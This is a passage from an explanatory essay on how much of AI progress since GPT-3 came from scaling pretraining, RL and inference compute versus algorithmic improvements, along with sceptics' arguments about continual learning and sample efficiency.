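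Sceptics were wrong that language-model systems could not handle unfamiliar puzzles, or could do so only far less efficiently than people. The narrower claim that scaling up pretraining is not enough by itself has held up better. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, language models that answer without extra reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

### Longer tasks and combined scores

Two broader measures also show rapid progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It gives models tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon may itself finish a one-hour task much sooner.

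METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, puts GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and the following month METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the growth since GPT-4.

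METR no longer has enough long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, so it cannot say how far beyond that these models have gone. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the shape of the curve that METR fits to the results.

A model that fails half the time is also hard to rely on. If its chance of a fatal error were the same in every minute of a task, the compounding formula would give a simple conversion. A 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would correspond to

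16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 5.2 hours

at 80 per cent reliability, and only 14 minutes at 99 per cent. Real errors are not spread so evenly, but the calculation shows why a model can complete an impressive two-day project and still need supervision on a short one. The 80 per cent horizon is growing quickly too. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that it doubled every 4.2 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so it remains useful after models reach the top of any single test. GPT-4 scores 125.8, o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, and Astra is roughly on that trend. On ARC-AGI-3, the record rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in just over five months. The index's steadier rise suggests that much of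 this suddenness comes from the test, on which models score almost nothing until they can work out what a game is about.

The index has no score that marks human-level performance, and a rise of ten points does not correspond to any particular new ability. It also shares the faults of its component tests. If developers train for many of those tests, combining the scores will not remove the resulting bias.

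### Where systems still fail

Current models still have trouble producing long pieces of work that function correctly. Google's Android Bench 2.0 contains 30 long programming tasks, such as moving a whole app to a new architecture. Pplware's *Próprio teste da Google arrasou o novo Gemini 4 Argon no Android* reports that the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 40 per cent of them, and Google's own Gemini 4 Argon on 21.3 per cent. Argon finished 81.8 per cent of the tasks, but most of what it produced failed the final checks. The test has no scores for human programmers, so it does not measure how far the models are below people.

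General AI models are also weak at a more mundane task, identifying cars. A single model of car may have thousands of variants, and a mechanic needs to know the exact one to order parts. Partly, a company that sells AI for vehicle repair, found that the best general model named the right variant for 4 cars in 20, even with the vehicle's identification number and web access. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports that human experts got 18 of 250 cars wrong on their first attempt. The company ran the comparison to promote its own product, which identified 19 in 20. That product uses manufacturers' data under licence, so the general models may have lacked information rather than intelligence.

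Open-ended research is a more serious test of generality because nobody knows the answer beforehand. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the findings fit a limit ARC Prize described in March: reasoning models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and a program can check the answer exactly. No program can check whether a research finding is worth having in the way that tests check software.

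Driving is Yann LeCun's favourite counterexample. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere without human help, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of recordings. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a reader's reply that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

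The same question affects how to interpret Astra beating the human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a player makes in a new game but not the player's earlier experience. By that measure, Astra learns faster than most people. If all the text and practice in its training also counted, it would learn far more slowly than any of them, though the comparison would then also have to include people's childhoods and perhaps their evolution.

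## How much of the progress since GPT-3 came from scale?

Between GPT-3 and the systems of 2026, developers scaled up pretraining, improved their algorithms and data, added reinforcement learning (RL), let models use more inference compute on each answer and built better harnesses. A new model usually combines several of these changes, so a higher score alone isn't enough to tell which of them raised it. The distinction matters because different readings of "scale alone" allow different changes.

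| Source of progress | Strictest reading it would support |
|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | Pretraining-only |
| More compute for RL | Whole-recipe |
| More inference compute | Whole-recipe |
| Better algorithms and data | Scale-plus-improvement |
| Better harness | Scale-plus-improvement |

RL is the hardest to classify as either scale or a new method. GPT-3's training did not include it, so adding it was a new method, but for a developer who already uses RL, using ten times as much compute on it is scaling. A critic of the scaling hypothesis can therefore call the first reasoning models an invention, while a supporter can count every improvement since then as scale. The harness is easier to classify, because more compute would not have produced the memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

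### GPT-4.5 and larger pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, comes closest to a public test of larger pretraining alone. It answered without the long hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5* that the company spread the run over several clusters of chips because no single cluster had enough capacity.

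OpenAI's launch results compared the model with GPT-4o, an earlier model without long reasoning, and with o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model. Scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests. It answered four times as many factual questions correctly as o3-mini, as one would expect if it had far more parameters, but solved fewer than half as many competition problems. *GPT 4.5* reports that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

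To check whether the returns to pretraining had fallen, tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta's methods probably changed little between them, so most of the difference in their performance should come from pretraining compute. Extending the Llama trend from GPT-4 to ten times its compute predicts benchmark scores roughly equal to GPT-4.5's, or slightly lower. This is evidence that pretraining still worked, but GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4, and newer data and methods could have kept it on the trend even if the returns to compute had fallen.

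A larger model can improve as much as the scaling trend predicts and still be a poor use of compute. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news outlet Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this a disaster, though he was inferring this from outside the company. A commenter on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimated that two strong Chinese models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

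### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute

Each whole-number GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times the training compute of the previous one. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

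This happened because compute had become more valuable in later stages of training. Until 2024, developers typically spent 100 times more on pretraining than on everything after it. Then researchers found ways to use RL to train models to reason, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new methods gives the same result as spending $200 million and $2 million without them. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

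OpenAI could have applied the new training to GPT-4.5 instead. Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than OpenAI had, with Anthropic ahead in coding. Other developers made similar choices. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

GPT-5 therefore counts against the pretraining-only reading as an account of progress in 2025. It doesn't show that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations would have failed, because OpenAI chose a cheaper route instead of trying one.

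The estimate also leaves out the compute used for experiments, which better algorithms partly depend on. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to answering users. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and, based on projections, $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final training run was smaller.

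Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. RL compute had been growing about tenfold every four months, and once it made up much of the total, it could not keep growing that fast without raising the total too. The leading companies don't publish their training compute, so outsiders can't easily check this forecast against Astra.

One large run from 2026 is unusually well documented. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion training tokens before RL. The usual rule of 6 operations per active parameter per token gives

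6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴

This is about 22 times as much as GPT-3 took, but 40 to 90 times less than the forum commenter's figures imply for GPT-4.5. The model scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025. Microsoft did not deliberately include text generated by language models in pretraining, tried to filter out any that was already on the web, and did not train the model to imitate another company's model. Its mathematical ability is therefore unlikely to have been copied from a larger system.

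### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, uses hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and implies a 22,000-fold gain over the period, or about 2.8-fold a year. In 2025 another team led by Ho combined results from many benchmarks and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year for recent models, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI*.

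The share of progress that came from scale depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a year's progress is equivalent to using 4 × 3 = 12 times the compute, and the additional hardware accounts for 56 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. If they improve sixfold, the total is 24 times and the hardware's share falls to 44 per cent.

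The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure covers pretraining, whereas benchmark scores also rise when developers add RL or train on tasks that resemble the tests. More basically, newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so a statistical fit to past models can attribute gains from compute to algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten.

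The answer also depends on whether one measures progress at the frontier or the decline in the compute needed to catch up with it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the company's new recipe reaches the same ability as its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. That is a large gain in about a year, but Meta may have been adopting methods that its competitors already had. A developer can also catch up with less compute through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. Because someone has to build the larger model first, the compute needed to reach last year's level can fall much faster than the compute needed to advance beyond this year's.

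### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying a compute factor by an algorithm factor assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from small transformers one at a time. Most changes, such as newer ways of normalising numbers or encoding word order, saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain that multiplying their separate gains would give.

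They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. At an easy loss target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder one 29 times less. If the LSTM's loss above the floor falls as C^−α with compute C, and the transformer's as C^−β, the saving grows in proportion to

C^(1 − α/β)

The saving is constant when the exponents are equal but grows with the budget when β is larger, so the transformer gave the largest benefit to developers with the biggest budgets.

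Replacing LSTMs with transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. Following Chinchilla's advice on model size instead of Kaplan and colleagues' reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements by about 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the combined reduction on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, think algorithmic gains came mostly from many small changes.

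This reconstruction rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. It also leaves out better training data and everything after 2023. The headline number doesn't show how much of the progress came after GPT-3, which was already a transformer and which OpenAI had sized roughly as Kaplan and colleagues advised. Relative to GPT-3's recipe, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues can account for up to 2023 are worth at most 3.7 × 2.6, or about tenfold.

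If algorithmic gains depend on scale, there is no single way to divide progress between algorithms and scale. Suppose that developers increase compute 1,000-fold and also adopt a new algorithm that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at the old scale and 100 at the new one. They reach a level that would have taken 100,000 times the original compute with the old algorithm. If one counts the extra compute first, scale contributed a factor of 1,000 and the algorithm 100. If one counts the algorithm first, it contributed a factor of 10 and scale 10,000. Both calculations are correct, but on a logarithmic scale the algorithm accounts for two-fifths of the progress in the first and one-fifth in the second.

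The choice of baseline has an even stronger effect on measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore be rapid even in years when nobody invents a new algorithm.

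Microsoft AI reports that the apparent benefits of a new method often shrink as the budget grows, so its researchers test each change on a series of increasingly large models before adopting it. This is compatible with the transformer's growing advantage, because Microsoft is describing all the candidates it tries, many of which it presumably rejects, while the transformer is famous because it did so well at scale. Small experiments can make a new method look better or worse than it is, so a laboratory needs a lot of compute even to find out which algorithms are better.

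### How RL scales

The RL behind most reasoning models uses mathematical or programming problems whose final answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours finding out how performance rises with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held out of training, and R₀ is its value at the start. C is the RL compute, M is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and A is the ceiling on R. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, with A = 60 per cent and B = 1. It scores 40 per cent when C = M, 56.4 per cent at ten times that compute, and 59.6 per cent at a hundred times. With B = 2 it would reach 59.6 per cent at ten times M, but no value of B would take it past 60.

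The curve predicts well within one run. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly forecast performance up to 100,000. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the forecast does not extend to unfamiliar kinds of work, although scores on the AIME also rose.

Methods differ in their ceilings as well as their speed, and some that lead at small budgets fall behind at large ones. In one experiment, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Longer chains of thought, larger training batches and a bigger model raised it too. A mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of its RL compute. The ceiling in the formula therefore applies only to one model, method and set of problems.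 Pretraining also contributes to gains that one might credit to RL, because RL can improve a larger pretrained model further.

Microsoft AI and Meta describe their RL gains as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Such gains could still reach a ceiling, since the middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the log-linear curve and the S-curve as approximations of the same process, and finds that forecasts from either are more reliable for some training mixtures and tests than for others.

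### Ord's estimate of the cost

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) argues that RL is an extremely inefficient way to use compute. It compares two graphs of AIME scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1. About a hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while about a hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66. Because the RL slope is about half as steep, going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL alone would take four factors of ten instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's curve for o3 fits this, rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

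Ord used estimates that 1,000 times more inference improves a model about as much as 100 times more training, which is one GPT generation. He reasoned that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so the same improvement would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. He links this to how little a model learns from each attempt. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, whereas pretraining gives it a correct answer for every token.

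RL nevertheless improved models for little extra compute at first, because developers started with so little of it. Raising RL from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9 per cent. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord thought other leading companies were close behind, and that after perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, developers could no longer scale up RL without greatly increasing total training compute.

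Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes come from a handful of points. Algorithms can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best method as with a standard one, though they used far less compute than OpenAI. Epoch adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of the budget.

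On Epoch's index, models continued to improve in 2026 at about the same rate as before. This doesn't refute Ord, whose claim was about one source of progress. Developers could have kept up the pace with larger pretraining, better RL methods or longer reasoning, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

If RL only makes a model use abilities it already had, pretraining deserves more of the credit for reasoning models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

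Models trained with RL did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. RL raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but reduces it on B to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

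Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest mathematics problems to check whether lucky guesses explained the result, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Of 25 very hard school-level problems that the base model had answered, 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. Base models also overtook RL-trained ones in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RL methods. They suggest that longer training, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might do more.

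Later studies found exceptions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, so the total number of solvable problems hid the gains. Cheng and colleagues found that RL most often improved single attempts and lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task on which the base model rarely succeeded, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent.

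Higher coverage does not prove that a model learned something new. If RL raises the chance of a rare but existing strategy from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 10 to 64 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the models' solutions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 per question, compared with the base model's 3.24, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model would never have used binary search.

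Evidence from the models' internals is also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were undetectable early in RL and became significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed which answers the model gave without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The studies looked at different features, so both may be right.

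*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the dispute less important. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on the same steps to 98 per cent, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that it could not solve before in a realistic number of attempts. On this account, the ability needed both pretraining, which supplied the steps, and RL, which made long solutions possible.

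### How much comes from longer reasoning?

RL also teaches models to use much longer chains of thought. To separate the two effects, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, which he assumed Anthropic had used as the starting point. He estimated what the newer model would score if it wrote no more tokens than the older one. Any gain up to that score comes from better training, and the rest comes from writing more tokens. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

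| Test | Better at the same length | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the hardest MATH problems, the model wrote up to 30 times as many tokens. Users pay for these tokens every time they ask a question, whereas a developer pays for training once. Ho and Berg at Epoch had earlier divided the gains about equally between training and hidden reasoning, but they credited training with all the gains that remained when hidden reasoning was off. Ord points out that even with it off, the model wrote about twice as much visible working as the older model.

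His percentages depend on the order of the calculation, just as the split between algorithms and scale does. The older model could not have gained those 45 points just by writing more, because RL made the longer reasoning productive. Epoch AI agrees that RL works largely by letting models use longer outputs, but notes that it also lets them do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute.

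The extra cost may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach a similar score, at around a third of the cost. If newer models need fewer tokens for the same problem, better training has replaced some of the inference compute that earlier models needed.

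### What outsiders can and cannot attribute

The best public evidence comes from comparisons that change one thing at a time. The Llama 3 models differ mainly in pretraining compute, Khatri and colleagues gave one model increasing amounts of RL, and users of gpt-oss-120b can change the length of its reasoning without changing its parameters. Performance rose in each case, so larger pretraining, RL and inference compute all contribute. The jump in mathematics and programming from late 2024 fairly clearly did not come from larger pretraining alone. GPT-4.5 had larger pretraining but not the long reasoning, and cheaper reasoning models beat it on competition problems.

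Outsiders cannot work out how much each source contributed to the progress between GPT-3 and a system such as Astra. A proper test would require pretraining a small and a large model on the same data, training one copy of each with RL, and running all four with several inference budgets and harnesses. That would show how much more the large model gains from RL than the small one. The leading companies may well have such results, but they release finished products, which differ in all these factors at once.

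Even with full disclosure, the answer would depend on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger model that wrote some of its training data. If it should, many small models are less efficient than they look, and more of their progress came from scale. The same question applies to the experiments that led to a better algorithm. At OpenAI in 2024, those experiments used more compute than the final training runs.

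The record since GPT-3 therefore gives little support to the pretraining-only reading, though pretraining caused much of the progress. Choosing between the whole-recipe and scale-plus-improvement readings is much harder, because developers increased compute and changed their methods throughout the period, and some of those methods were worth adopting only because the compute was available.

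## Which abilities do sceptics say scale cannot supply?

Many AI researchers doubt that further scaling will lead to AGI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

Some press reports changed the meaning of this result. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that respondents said scaling "will not be sufficient", which is stronger than "unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced the broader, vaguer phrase "current AI approaches" with large language models. The original phrase could cover RL and tools as well as pretraining, and it doesn't specify whether ordinary improvements count, so respondents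 may have been rejecting different readings of "scale alone".

The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and 55 per cent answered those on reasoning and 31 per cent those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). The 76 per cent may therefore be a share of those who chose the AGI questions rather than of all 475.

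Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, reports a panel's forecasts from late 2025 of how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a top score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute had earlier found similar underestimates on three other benchmarks, including MMLU.

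That miss is smaller than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader commented on the article that the four leading models at the time of the forecast had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. But the panel's next forecasts soon looked low too. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year a model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. On 8 May, while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's figure at 3.1 hours.

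These errors concern benchmarks, so they don't refute the AAAI respondents, who were judging the route to AGI. But they do make a survey of opinion weak evidence. Henry Kautz, who chaired one of the AAAI report's chapters, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

Sceptics make a better case when they name an ability that scale has failed to produce. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any. This claim is hard to believe for planning and reliability, since METR's time horizons grew from minutes to many hours in three years, but it is easier to defend for continual learning.

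### Learning after training

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence. For example, a new employee who is told on Monday how the office files invoices still knows on Friday, and files them faster. Most AI systems lack this ability because their parameters stay fixed after training, so something a user explains in one conversation is lost in the next unless the harness has saved it.

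Richard Sutton regards language models' inability to learn continually from experience as a basic flaw. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate what people have written, whereas an intelligent agent acts, sees what happens and learns from it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel the following month that AGI was about a decade away and named continual learning among the things that current agents lack.

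Developers can't simply keep training a model while it is in use. Adjusting its parameters for a new task also changes how it handles old ones, and its performance on those can collapse, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Someone also has to turn the messy record of a day's work into useful training examples. If a model learned each customer's business, its developer would have to store a separate version for every customer and repeat the training with each new release.

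Developers and users can work around frozen parameters in several ways. A model can learn within its context window, as GPT-3 did when it picked up a task from a few examples. But gpt-oss-120b's window holds only 131,072 tokens, or about 98,000 words, which an employee who reads and writes 10,000 words a day would fill in two working weeks. The harness can also save notes and retrieve them later. This can make a large difference, as Astra's scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show, though having instructions for a task is not the same as being practised at it. Developers also release a new model every few months with more recent training data, but that data rarely includes what one customer taught the old model.

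Steven Byrnes, who doubted in 2020 that transformers could efficiently emulate the brain's algorithms, argues that in-context learning will never be enough. His post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) is about models that learn by imitation, as they do in pretraining. Suppose developers train a model on complete records of thousands of people learning chess, then show it a beginner's first week. To predict how this beginner will play three years later, the model has to work out everything the beginner will discover in between. In effect, it must run a learning algorithm inside a network whose parameters no longer change.

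One possible answer is that in-context learning already approximates such an algorithm. On this view, the model weighs the possible explanations of what it has read, as a good statistician would. Byrnes replies that the model can choose only among explanations its training prepared it to consider, and that the right one may lie far outside that range, however long the context. A program could instead collect the model's experiences and repeatedly retrain it on them. Byrnes doubts this would work but doesn't try to prove that it would fail. He argues that any learning would then come from the retraining loop, which imitation would not have produced.

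Developers already run a loop of this kind when they train a model with RL on its own attempts, but they switch it off before release. Some people who accept Byrnes's reasoning still expect modest additions to be enough, such as periodically retraining a model on its own best work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and a long context could provide most of the same benefits.

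The evidence so far suggests that models do not gain long-term memory storage just by getting bigger. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for it on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. If a retraining loop or a better memory supplies this ability, the scaling hypothesis will have been wrong about it in the version that relies on pretraining alone. Supporters of the version that allows for improvements as well as scale could call the addition ordinary engineering.

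### How much data does a learner need?

Sceptics often add a second complaint, that neural networks have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need far too much data to learn anything. A system that learned continually but needed 100 times as many examples as a person would not be much use in an office, because a colleague who can show a new recruit a task five or ten times would have to show the system 500 or 1,000 times.

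Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 225 billion words, more than 2,000 times as many. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 33.55 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which is 250,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has heard.

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what a transformer would learn from a child's share of words. One hundred million words is about 133 million tokens, so the data term would be

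2085.43 / (1.33 × 10⁸)^0.3658 ≈ 2.2

Even an infinitely large model would then have a loss of about 4.0 nats, equivalent to choosing among more than 50 equally likely tokens. The same formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.0, equivalent to 7 or 8 tokens. The 4.0 figure extrapolates the formula well below the 5 billion tokens of DeepMind's smallest training runs, and it assumes that the model is trained on the data only once, although repeating the data would help. Still, a model that uncertain could not hold a conversation, which a 13-year-old can do.

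Words are only part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has often pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry something like 2 million bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A young child's eyes send the brain about as much data as there is in the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that text alone is too poor a source to learn from. But the same estimate weakens the complaint that models need far more data than children do. Neither conclusion is secure, since most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people who are born blind learn to speak and reason well.

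Another common reply is that evolution did the child's pretraining. Amodei made a version of this argument in the same interview, suggesting that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. But evolution can pass on only a little information. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte and has to describe the whole body, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. Evolution could have handed down a good learning algorithm and some useful instincts, but it can't have handed down anything like a trained network's store of knowledge.

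Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, made a related point to Patel in November 2025. People learn mathematics and programming from few examples, even though neither existed for most of our evolutionary history. Instincts might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but Sutskever took the newer skills as a sign that people have a better way of learning in general. The small size of the genome suggests that the design for such a learner can be compact, but it may still be hard to find, since evolution had far more computation to search with than any company has.

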